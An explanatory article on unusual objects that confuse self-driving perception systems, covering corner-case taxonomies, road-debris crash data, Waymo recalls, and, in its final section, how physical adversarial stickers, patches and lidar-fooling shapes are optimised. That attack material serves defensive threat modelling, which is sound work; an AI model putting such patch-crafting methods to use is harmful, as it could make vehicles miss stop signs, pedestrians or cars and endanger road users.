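# Physical point anomalies and deep learning perception: how they arise, why models fail on them and how to catch them

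## What a point anomaly is and how a perception model works

In machine perception, a point anomaly is a single object, marking or small region of a scene that by itself does not fit a model's training data. Point anomalies matter most for self-driving cars and other machines that act on a model's output, because a model can be confidently wrong about an object that its training data never covered. Some arise by accident, as when a mattress slides off a roof rack onto a motorway. Others are deliberate, such as a printed pattern that someone sticks to a road sign to make a model err.

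Lost cargo is a typical accidental anomaly. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites a figure, reported in 2004, of 25,000 crashes a year from road debris in the United States, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo. Pinggera's group placed 37 types of obstacle on German streets, including a wooden pallet and a football, and drove towards them with a stereo camera, whose two lenses give distance as well as an image. The obstacles cover only 0.12% of the pixels in the test images, according to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a later benchmark for the same kind of object. The group used geometry to find them, testing whether the surface in each small patch of the image lay flat like a road or rose out of it. They thought it would be difficult to train a network to recognise the obstacles, since lost cargo is by definition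 of unknown type.

In the best-known deliberate case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attached black and white stickers to a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 fixed positions. A network they had trained to tell 17 American road signs apart labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video taken from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour. The network labelled the sign without stickers correctly in every frame. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers built the small network themselves and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they let the crop vary at random, the share of images labelled "Speed Limit 45" fell to about 70%.

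In both cases the camera works properly and most of the scene is ordinary, but one small region contains something with no close match in the training data. That content reaches the model through the lens, without anyone altering the car's software. The network's list of labels has no correct entry for a pallet, but it does include "stop", which the network fails to output. This difference affects every remedy.

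### From the sensor to the planner

A perception system turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Cameras are inexpensive and record fine detail, but they measure distance poorly at long range. Radar times the return of radio waves, and lidar times the return of laser light. Both measure distance well but at a coarser resolution. Many vehicles carry more than one kind of sensor. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for automated vehicles, one network processes camera images and another processes lidar data. Each network outputs a list of objects with positions in a shared coordinate frame.

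The networks do one of three jobs. A classifier gives one label to a whole image or to a crop, as in the stop-sign experiment. A detector draws a box around each object and labels the box. A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel. All three usually choose from a list of classes that the developers fix before training. For street scenes, the common list is the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of annotated street images. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gives the full list, which includes road, sidewalk, building, pole, vegetation, sky, person, car, truck and bicycle, but no pallet, mattress or animal.

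Training consists of showing the network many images with their correct labels and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs match the labels. After that the weights stay fixed while the car drives. For each label the network computes a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into numbers that look like probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network has three labels and the logits for one pixel are 4 for road, 2 for car and 1 for person. Softmax converts these to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the software reports the label with the largest value, road. The values always add up to one (apart from rounding), even when none of the labels fits the pixel. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −8 and −9 would give the same 0.84 for road. The low logits show how weakly the input matched all the labels,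 but softmax discards that information.

Picking the largest value discards more information, because a program that receives only the winning label cannot tell a narrow result from a clear one. With the sign five feet away and the camera at 15 degrees, the network of Eykholt and colleagues gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30. From 40 feet, straight on, the figures were 0.68 and 0.14. Chan and colleagues write that a network trained on a closed set of classes cannot answer "none of the known categories" and tends to be overconfident when an object outside those classes appears.

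The last stage is the planner, software that uses the labels and positions to choose a path and a speed. When the planner is a separate program, those labels and positions are its only information about the pallet. If the segmentation network labels the pallet's pixels as road, the planner's input contains no obstacle to brake for. If it labels them as car, the vehicle will probably slow down or steer around the pallet, so the wrong label does little harm. Some newer systems instead train a single network to turn camera images into driving decisions. This removes the explicit list of labels between the stages, but the network still depends on its training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) describes the open-ended variety of the road as a major unsolved challenge for these systems too.

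### Kinds of anomaly and levels of corner case

The word "point" comes from the general study of anomaly detection, which covers bank fraud and hospital records as well as images. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, call an individual data instance a point anomaly if it is anomalous compared with the rest of the data. Their example is a card payment far above what the customer normally spends. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. For example, a temperature of 35 degrees Fahrenheit is normal in winter but strange in July. A collective anomaly is a group of related instances that are unusual together, though each may be normal on its own.

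*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of all three on the road. A bear in a residential street is a point anomaly. A tree that a storm has thrown across the road is contextual, since trees are familiar and only the location is unusual. A demonstration that fills a city street is collective, because the network's training data included plenty of pedestrians but never so many at once. The "point" in a table of card payments is a whole record, while in a camera image it is a region, and the rest of the image can be normal.

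Which type of anomaly an object is depends on the model's training data. A traffic cone lying in the fast lane is a contextual anomaly if the network's label list includes cones, and a point anomaly if it does not. Chandola and colleagues make the related observation that a point anomaly can also count as contextual once the analyst considers the context.

Driving research has a finer scheme, which classifies corner cases, or inputs for which the training data give a model little or no guidance. Breitenstein's group sorts them into five levels, from those that should, in theory, be easiest to detect to those that should be hardest.

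| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values in part or all of the image | A leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The general look of the surroundings | Heavy snow; driving on the left after crossing to Britain |
| Object | One unfamiliar thing | A bear in the street; a person with a wheeled walking frame |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree; a demonstration |
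| Scenario | A course of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

The scheme puts the "single-point anomaly" at the object level. The anomaly need not be solid, and one of the listed examples is the shadow of a pedestrian still hidden behind a wall. Stickers on a stop sign are not listed separately, but they fit the object level best because the change stays within one object. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that tests how planners respond to rare hazards, still uses these levels, describing corner cases as ranging from changes in the sensor image and unusual objects to rare configurations and dangerous interactions.

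A scheme built on examples has a weakness, because people choose the examples and tend to pick what a human driver would find difficult. Breitenstein's group list a rush-hour traffic jam as a collective anomaly. Schmidt and colleagues object to calling traffic jams anomalies, because BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that operate only in traffic jams and for which a jam is therefore normal.

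### A definition from the training data

Earlier definitions included danger in the term's meaning. Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture may be unpredictable, but it does not qualify because it is in the sky. This definition is close to what a safety engineer cares about, but applying it requires first deciding what is relevant.

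Schmidt's group leave relevance out and look only at the data. Let x be what the sensor records, y the correct label, and P the distribution of such pairs in the training set. A new observation is then a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

Taken literally, this definition would cover every new photograph, since none matches a training image pixel for pixel. In practice, one has to estimate how densely the training images are packed around the new one. The group does this by comparing the internal activations that images produce in a network.

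They divide corner cases into two types. In a semantic corner case, which is local, the image as a whole looks like the training data, P(x) > 0, but part of it does not, and the label for that part has almost no probability, P(y) ≈ 0. The pallet is an example. In a covariate corner case, which is global, the labels are all familiar, P(y) > 0, but the whole image looks different, P(x) ≈ 0, as fog does to a network trained in clear weather. The object level of the older scheme falls under the semantic type, and the pixel and domain levels fall under the covariate type. Whether a scene-level case is a corner case depends on the network. A fallen tree is not one for a network whose output for a tree does not change with the tree's position. Some scenario-level cases are not perception problems, because no single image contains the missing information. For example, a camera cannot see a child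 hidden behind a parked car, so the remedy is to drive slowly.

The stickered stop sign does not fit neatly into this division. It does not meet the formal definition of a semantic anomaly, because its label is common in the training data, or that of a covariate anomaly, because the image as a whole is ordinary. The group wrote the formulas with objects such as pallets and bears in mind, but their written description also includes unknown variants of known categories among semantic anomalies, and the sign fits best there.

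"Close to zero" is a matter of degree, as one of the group's experiments illustrates. They added simulated fog of three densities to Cityscapes images and measured how well a detector could tell foggy images from clear ones. Given a random foggy image and a random clear one, the detector rated the foggy one as less familiar about 68% of the time with the lightest fog and 98.5% of the time with the densest. Guessing would give 50%. Over the same range, the accuracy of the better of two segmentation networks, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 76% to 68%. Light fog was hard to detect and reduced accuracy little, which fits a definition by degree. The two types can also occur together. When the group added light fog to the Lost and Found images, one network's false alarms rose from 26% to 45% of normal pixels at the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle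 pixels, while the other network's stayed at about 16%.

By this definition, a corner case stops being one when developers add the relevant data to the training set. Ordinary fog, for example, is not a corner case for a network trained on foggy images. Manufacturers can organise their work around this. *Connected Dependability Cage* records unfamiliar scenes during operation and feeds them back into training. But the definition only concerns what the training data covers. The retrained network may still label the object incorrectly, and a few pictures of one pallet may do little to help it recognise a pallet of another colour seen from the side.

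The literature often merges the terms "anomaly" and "corner case", but here an anomaly is a thing in the world, and a corner case is the gap in the model that it exposes. Retraining can close the gap while a pallet still lies on the road, and a car whose model was trained on different data may have a gap that another car lacks. Lost and Found mixes the two by labeling children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. Chan and colleagues had to remove the Lost and Found images showing either one to test fairly on unfamiliar objects. They also found that no list of classes gives a sharp border, since a van or a rickshaw may or may not count as a car. Their benchmark therefore has a second task in which models must detect any obstacle on the road, familiar or not, which is often more useful for a vehicle about to hit one.

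### Physical realisability and intent

An anomaly is physically realisable if it can exist in the world and affect the model through its sensors, without access to the digital input. A pallet on the road clearly meets this definition, but deliberate anomalies need checking, because much of the research on deceiving neural networks changes image files directly. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes digital attacks, which alter pixel values, from physical attacks, which alter real-world signals such as road signs or light. Stickers, patterns on clothing, textures projected onto a sign and patches disguised as stains on the road are all physically realisable, but a device that intercepts the camera's data before the computer processes them is not. Researchers showed that physical attacks were possible when they printed altered images, photographed the prints and found that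 the photographs still caused errors. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), this meant that attackers no longer needed access to the model's data feed.

Eykholt and colleagues name four difficulties that the physical world also creates for an attacker. The pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. It can cover only the object, because the attacker can't control the background. It must be strong enough for a camera to register, which rules out the invisible changes that are possible in a digital image. Its colours must also be ones a printer can reproduce.

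Surveys of driving anomalies often leave out objects designed to deceive a model. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) uses "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably, covers only natural, external cases and excludes adversarial attacks. That boundary is reasonable for a survey of detection methods, but it is less useful to someone who has to protect a vehicle, because both kinds of object reach the same network through the same camera, and intent is not visible in the image. Eykholt's group shaped some of their stickers to resemble graffiti, which is common on real signs and is not designed to deceive a model. A car approaching such a sign has to respond before anyone can establish whether the marks are graffiti or an attack. More recent work has begun to cover both kinds of anomaly together. The test scenarios in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring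 for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) include unusual cargo, reflections and adversarial projections in a single taxonomy of 112 cases.

Intent does matter once a defence is in place, because an attacker who learns how the detector works can design the next sticker to evade it. Chandola and colleagues noted in 2009 that malicious adversaries adapt so that their actions appear normal. Lost cargo does not change in response to a better detector, so a measured detection rate for pallets should hold while the pallets, roads and software stay much the same.

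## Anomalies that arise without anyone intending them

A list of the natural anomalies that vehicles are likely to meet can stay useful for years, but it has to be specific to a place. Engineers approve a driving system for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which together make up its operational design domain. A taxi in a desert city needs a different list from a lorry on a mountain motorway. *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016) found that rocks and boulders were a common source of debris in one of the sampled jurisdictions and uncommon in the rest. About 33% of debris crashes happened on Interstate highways, compared with 8% of other crashes, so a service that adds motorways to its area should probably expect more debris.

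### Grouping anomalies by physical origin

Objects of similar physical origin tend to cause problems in the same part of the system, so sorting the entries by origin is useful. Most cases fall into four groups.

The most obvious unintended anomalies are objects that do not belong on the road, such as debris, lost cargo and animals. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), a study by the American motoring charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, categorises the debris in 426 police crash reports from Michigan. Tyres were the most common object, with 68 cases. Mattresses or box springs appeared seven times, sofas six times and kayaks five. There were also many rarer objects, including a chicken coop, a cattle trough and a child's playhouse. In about a fifth of the crashes, the police did not identify the object. Developers can collect thousands of pictures of tyres and give tyres their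 own label, but few will do the same for objects as rare as chicken coops.

Another group consists of known objects in unseen forms, such as an overturned lorry, a vehicle on tow at an odd angle, or a person carrying a door or walking on crutches. The network has a suitable label for these objects and may choose it, but the software can still fail later if it assumes that a lorry faces the way it is going or that a pedestrian moves at a certain speed. Some of these objects are new rather than rare. In their survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) mention e-scooters, which needed special attention from developers when they first appeared.

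Thin or low objects, such as poles, chains and gates, are hard to detect partly because sensors collect so little data from them. If a camera spreads 2,000 pixels over a 50-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 1.3 centimetres at 30 metres, so a chain two centimetres thick is only one or two pixels high. If the software shrinks the image before processing it, as many networks require, the chain may disappear.

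The last group is images of objects, such as posters, reflections and pictures painted on vehicles. They tend to cause the opposite error, in which the model reports a person or car that is not there. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van may closely resemble the cyclists in the training data, so a method that looks for unfamiliar content is unlikely to flag it. The clue is the geometry, because the photograph is flat and stays at the same distance as the van's doors. Reflections are harder to detect this way, because a shop window can show a moving car at what looks like a plausible distance.

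### How often debris causes crashes

Only the debris group has good national statistics. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that each year from 2018 to 2023, road debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes in the United States, with about 5,500 injuries and 72 deaths. Lost and Found cites an older estimate of 25,000 crashes, for 2001. The increase does not show that the amount of debris on the roads has doubled because, as Tefft explains, the older estimate counted only cargo and parts that had come off vehicles, while the later ones include things like fallen trees.

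Official figures for injuries and deaths are much higher. According to the *2023 Secure Vehicle Load fact sheet* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collisions with objects on the road injured about 16,900 people a year from 2016 to 2020. For 2022, the motoring association AAA cites NHTSA figures of 895 deaths and 17,203 injuries from unsecured loads and debris.

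Much of the gap comes from how police forms record a crash. National databases have no entry for "debris", only broader codes such as a collision with a "non-fixed object". The AAA Foundation therefore read 901 Michigan reports with such codes to see how many involved debris. It confirmed debris in 74% of the crashes without injuries but in only 28% of those with deaths or serious injuries. In many of the rest, the object was wreckage from the same crash or from one just before it. Without correcting for this, the foundation would have estimated about 13,000 injuries and 256 deaths a year from its national data. That injury figure is fairly close to the official one, but the death figure is still far below it, so the regulator probably also uses a wider definition. The foundation's estimate depends on Michigan being typical, and the foundation acknowledges that the true number of deaths could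 be higher.

The breakdown by type of crash is more useful than the totals for deciding how a vehicle should react to debris. Crashes that happened after a driver tried to avoid an object account for 11% of the crashes but nearly half of the deaths. That is about six deaths per 1,000 crashes, compared with fewer than one per 1,000 when a vehicle hit the debris or the debris hit the vehicle. An inventory should therefore record both the object and what lies around it, because a box in the lane is more dangerous where the only way round it leads into traffic.

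### Waymo's recalls over single objects

Crash statistics describe what human drivers hit. For driverless cars, the most detailed public evidence comes from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Like any carmaker, Waymo must file a recall report with the regulator when it finds a safety defect. Because Waymo owns its taxis, a recall usually means a software update, often finished before the company files the report. Three of its recalls concern single objects.

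NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, while driving straight ahead in a lane meant for turning. The pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo taxi came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A towed vehicle normally follows in line, but this one's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it kept travelling out of line. Waymo (2024) called this a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The recall covered 444 vehicles, which were fixed by an update installed between 20 December and 12 January. The second collision shows that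 cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same object, a risk peculiar to fleets.

The pole case, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), began on 21 May 2024, when an empty taxi pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. The report lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
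- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The report does not define the damage score, but it appears to estimate how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the software had detected an object but rated it nearly harmless to hit, which might be the right rating for a plastic bag. In this recall, which covered 672 vehicles, Waymo updated the software and added hard edges around such poles to its maps.

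Collisions with gates and chains took longer to resolve. In May 2024 NHTSA cited seven, the earliest from December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection, but doesn't break down the sixteen by cause. Waymo finished installing new software on the whole fleet in December 2024 and filed the recall, for 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no figure.

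A detector of unfamiliar objects would have been of limited help in these cases. The collision with the pickup resulted from a wrong prediction, and in the collision with the pole, the system had apparently seen the pole but misjudged the consequences of hitting it. Only some of the collisions with gates and chains may have been failures to detect the object. An alarm could still have made the cars more cautious around the pickup and the pole if it had fired and the planner had acted on it. But Waymo wrote these accounts itself, and in all three reports it marked the field for the cause of the defect "not reported".

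### Recalls in which the objects were familiar

Waymo's 2026 recalls are larger, and most of them concern things that a perception system should recognize easily. On 20 April, an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Another detector would only have detected the same hazard again. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped 3,791 vehicles from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

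On six occasions in April, Waymo taxis in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

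*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo taxis were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and still had no final remedy at the end of November.

Cones and signs are common on roads, so each one should get a low anomaly score on its own, but their arrangement shows that the lane is closed. Breitenstein and colleagues classify a similar case, a crossroads where a construction site has added many more signs, as a scene-level anomaly. A network can label every cone correctly while the planner still treats the gap between two of them as a way through.

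The other November recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the filing's account of a collision on 8 May. An officer signalled a taxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the taxi moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had to retain the officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer, so the anomaly lay in the sequence of events, and each image may have looked ordinary on its own. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

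An update does not always work, either. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, after 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

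These cases are a reason to list closed lanes, floods and hand signals separately in an inventory of anomalies. Testing for them requires whole scenes and sequences, and a team that placed only strange objects in front of its cars would miss them.

### Where the entries come from

Crash records are a natural first source because they show that an object occurs on real roads and can do harm, but they leave out everything that drivers avoided without crashing. In Utah, highway patrol troopers respond to more than 70 calls a day about road debris, according to the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Year-To-Date 2026 Unsecured Load Crash Statistics* (2026). Unsecured loads cause an average of about 741 crashes a year in the state, or two a day, according to FOX 13 News' *Unsecured loads cause hundreds of crashes and multiple deaths in Utah*. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, and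 several people may call about one object, but the calls are still the better guide to how often a vehicle will meet debris. *Hazardous Driving* (2015), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, notes that some states' crash forms have no field for an unsecured load. The AAA Foundation's count excludes live animals and work zones, so these need another source. Human crash data will also contain almost nothing about images of objects, such as those on posters, because people seldom brake for them.

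Recall reports fill part of that gap, because they show what causes a machine to make errors. But they arrive late. Waymo filed the recall for gates and chains almost two and a half years after the first collision that the regulator cited. Each recall also covers only one company's design, and only failures serious enough to count as a safety defect. Disengagement reports, which record when a human takes over from the software during testing, catch milder problems, but they depend on the safety driver noticing something. If the car mistakes a pallet for road but happens to be in the other lane, nobody intervenes and the error goes unrecorded.

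A company with many cars on the road can also search its own recordings. Breitenstein and colleagues describe running a corner-case detector over large amounts of stored data to select scenes for training and testing. Unlike public statistics, this search provides local examples in the format that the car's own sensors record. However, it misses anomalies that the detector does not recognize, such as a sofa that it classifies as a car with high confidence. Teams can reduce this problem by also searching for other signs of trouble, such as hard braking, or by using notes from the people on board, which Rahmani and colleagues consider particularly valuable for new and unique situations. None of these searches can find an object that the fleet has not yet encountered.

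For those objects, a team has to rely on experts to list triggering conditions, which are circumstances that could set off a failure. Rahmani and colleagues describe three steps. First, the experts collect factors that could cause trouble, drawing on traffic rules, crash causes, the sensors' physical limits and the incident logs of earlier vehicles. Second, they describe each situation in a standard vocabulary, so that a program can combine entries and search databases for them. Third, they decide which situations deserve attention, mainly by exposure (how often the situation occurs) and severity (how bad the outcome could be). They exclude a strange object far from the road at this step.

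Experts can also extend what the data show. If recordings contain cars ahead braking at up to 4.6 metres per second squared, a tester may try 6. Experts can combine conditions too, but this can produce unrealistic cases. One of the survey's examples joins heavy rain, a speed of at least 100 km/h and a bend with a radius of 100 metres or less. Taking that bend at that speed requires a sideways acceleration of at least 7.7 metres per second squared, nearly 80% of gravity. Ordinary tyres usually can't manage that on a soaked road, so the car would probably leave the road before its perception system mattered. The survey warns that expert lists can include imaginary cases and miss real ones, and it recommends checking each entry against real-world data.

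A few rows for a taxi service in Phoenix show how the sources fit together.

| Entry | Evidence so far | Possible error | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre on a freeway | 68 cases in the Michigan crash reports | Hitting it, or swerving into another vehicle | Local debris calls to the highway patrol |
| Vehicle towed backwards at an angle | Two Phoenix collisions in 2023 | Wrong prediction of its path | How often tow trucks pull vehicles this way |
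| Utility pole inside the road boundary | One Phoenix collision in 2024 | Treating it as harmless to hit | Which alleys have such poles |
| Chain or gate across the way | 16 Waymo collisions, 2022–2024 | Missing it, or responding wrongly | Which entrances have one, and when it is closed |
| Life-size picture of a person on a van | Expert suggestion only | Braking for nothing | Whether fleet recordings contain any |

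The first row could be split into hundreds, one for each kind of object that has fallen off a truck. It is more practical to describe debris by the properties that matter in a collision, such as height, weight and stiffness, and by how well it reflects laser light, and then choose a few test objects for each combination. A wooden crate can then stand in for a chicken coop of about the same size. This works for judging whether a car can detect and avoid an obstacle. It works less well for a network that relies on appearance, because a crate and a coop of equal size can look quite different, so the test objects should also vary in colour and texture.

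## Objects and markings made to deceive a model

An adversarial object is a physical object, marking or light pattern that someone designs to make a model err. A picture on a van may unintentionally make a car brake, but an attacker who wants the car to brake can choose the picture and its position, and test versions on a similar model until one works. Crash records and recall reports are little help in predicting adversarial objects, because an attacker can use something that has never appeared on a road. Planning a defence therefore starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can touch.

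### Stating a threat model

Attacks on detectors usually have one of two aims. A hiding attack stops the model from detecting a real object, such as a pedestrian or a parked lorry. An appearing attack makes the model report an object that is not there. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign did both, since the network failed to recognise the stop sign and reported a speed limit instead.

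An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). When the crop around the stickered sign varied, the network output a wrong label about 90% of the time and the target label, "Speed Limit 45", about 70% of the time. The 90% figure matters more for safety because missing a stop sign is dangerous whatever label the network gives it.

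In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to a pattern would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or has to develop the pattern on a different model and hope that it also works on the real one. Eykholt's group assumed a white-box attacker. They argued that someone could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's network, and that future defences should start from what a powerful attacker can do.

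Physical access matters as much as knowledge. An attacker who can reach the target can put stickers on a sign or cargo on a roof. One who can't may be able to hang a poster at the roadside or walk past in a patterned shirt. A defence that inspects only the surface of detected objects would miss the poster. The attacker may not need to hide the pattern from people, because many systems run without anyone checking their inputs and passers-by may take a strange pattern for art, as Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Patch*.

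For a shuttle on a fixed route, a threat model might describe a passer-by who wants the shuttle to fail to detect pedestrians at one crossing. This person has downloaded a popular open detector, does not have the weights of the shuttle's own detector, and can put a poster on a nearby wall. The test team would then know to optimise posters on the open detector, keep them clear of the pedestrians and film them from the shuttle's lane. A requirement that the shuttle be "robust to adversarial attacks" would be too vague to test.

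### How an attacker searches for a pattern

Most of the published attacks solve some version of one optimisation problem. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, give it in a general form:

δ* = arg max over δ of E[ J( f( A(δ, x, t) ), y ) ]

Here δ is the pattern, stored as a grid of colour values, x is an image of a scene, and y is the correct output for that image. The viewing conditions t include the pattern's position, size, angle and brightness. The function A applies these conditions to the pattern and pastes it into the image, and f is the model. J is the loss, which measures how wrong an output is and which training reduces by changing the model's weights. E is the average over many scenes and viewing conditions. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pattern to increase the loss.

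An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, samples new scenes and conditions, and repeats. For a targeted attack, Brown's group instead maximise the average log-probability of the label they want, which was "toaster" in their best-known demonstration. An attacker without the gradient can search by trial and error, keeping the candidates that work best and varying them.

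Averaging over viewing conditions, called expectation over transformation, handles changes in distance, angle and light. It favours patterns that work fairly well from many positions over patterns that work perfectly from one. Averaging over scenes handles changes in background in the same way. But the average covers only the conditions the attacker included. Eykholt's group suspected that computer-generated changes would miss some physical effects, so they also used real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles.

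To keep the colours printable, Eykholt's group add a non-printability score to the quantity that they minimise:

N(δ) = Σ over colours c in the pattern of ( Π over printable colours q of |c − q| )

If a colour in the pattern exactly matches a printable colour, one factor in its product is zero, so the colour adds nothing to the score. A colour far from every printable one adds a lot. The search therefore tends towards colours that will print roughly as intended.

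A smoothness term deals with detail that is too fine to make or to sense. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, optimise a solid shape, which they describe by the corner points of a mesh. For each point vᵢ they measure the distance to the average position of its neighbours, and they add up the squares:

S = Σᵢ ‖ vᵢ − mean of the neighbours of vᵢ ‖²

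The penalty is large for a spike and small for a gently curved surface. Attacks on cameras often similarly penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera blurs adjacent dots of colour together at a distance.

Put together, a targeted attack with both penalties minimises

E[ J( f( A(δ, x, t) ), y* ) ] + α·N(δ) + β·S(δ),

where y* is the output the attacker wants, and α and β set how much each penalty counts. Eykholt's group also use a mask that confines the change to the surface of the sign, and a term that keeps the change small. Each restriction usually makes the pattern weaker in simulation but more likely to survive being made and photographed.

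### From road signs to a rooftop object

Eykholt's group also tested a second sign classifier, which they trained mostly on German signs. With stickers on a stop sign, it output "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of 15 fixed positions and in 87.5% of the frames from a moving car. The group expected a real car to take a vote over several frames before acting, but that would not have helped much here because most of the frames were misclassified. They also put a single sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception-v3, a general-purpose classifier from 2015, labelled the oven a phone in nine of ten photographs.

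Those stickers work only on the object they were made for. Brown's group wanted a patch that would work in any scene, and optimised it on five classifiers published between 2014 and 2016. One of these, VGG16, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the group put the printed patch on the table, the label was "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into images at the same size as the patch, was much less effective. The group suggested that a classifier learns to pick the most salient item because it can give only one label per image, and that the patch was more salient than any real object.

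This explanation implies that a detector, which can report many objects, should report a toaster and still report the banana. An earlier attack on detectors, DPatch, had much the same effect: the detector often reported the patch with high confidence while still finding the other objects. Lee and Kolter searched for a patch that raised the loss on the objects already in the scene, rather than one the detector would report. Their patch suppressed most detections even though it touched none of the objects.

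Their target was YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how often its detections are correct. Pasting the patch at random places in test images lowered the score from 55.4 to 13.8 when even very uncertain detections were counted. At the stricter confidence threshold usual for live video, the score fell from 40.9 to 7.2. Under the same conditions, DPatch lowered the two scores only to 39.6 and 26.8. It had lowered the first score to 9.2 when it was placed in a fixed corner of the image and used colour values outside the range that any screen or printer can show. An attack that looks strong on a computer can therefore lose most of its effect under realistic limits on position and colour.

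Lee and Kolter also printed their patch and held it in front of a webcam. It made the detector miss objects, including moving ones. However, it affected objects further from the patch less, and it did not hide some that the detector had found with high confidence. They suggested that a sign on a pavement could hide pedestrians and cars from a vehicle, but the webcam demonstration did not test that.

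Tu's group extended the idea to lidar, which required optimising an object's shape instead of its colours. They designed an object to sit on a car's roof and hide the whole car from a lidar detector. Their main target was PIXOR, a detector from 2018. They calculated where laser beams would strike the object and added those points to recorded scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The object hid cars in about 80% of cases. A randomly shaped object on the roof reduced detection only slightly, so most of the effect came from the particular shape. The group chose the roof partly because people already carry canoes and furniture there, so the object would be plausible on a real street. The success rate comes from simulated laser points, and a real object would have to work despite errors in construction and measurement.

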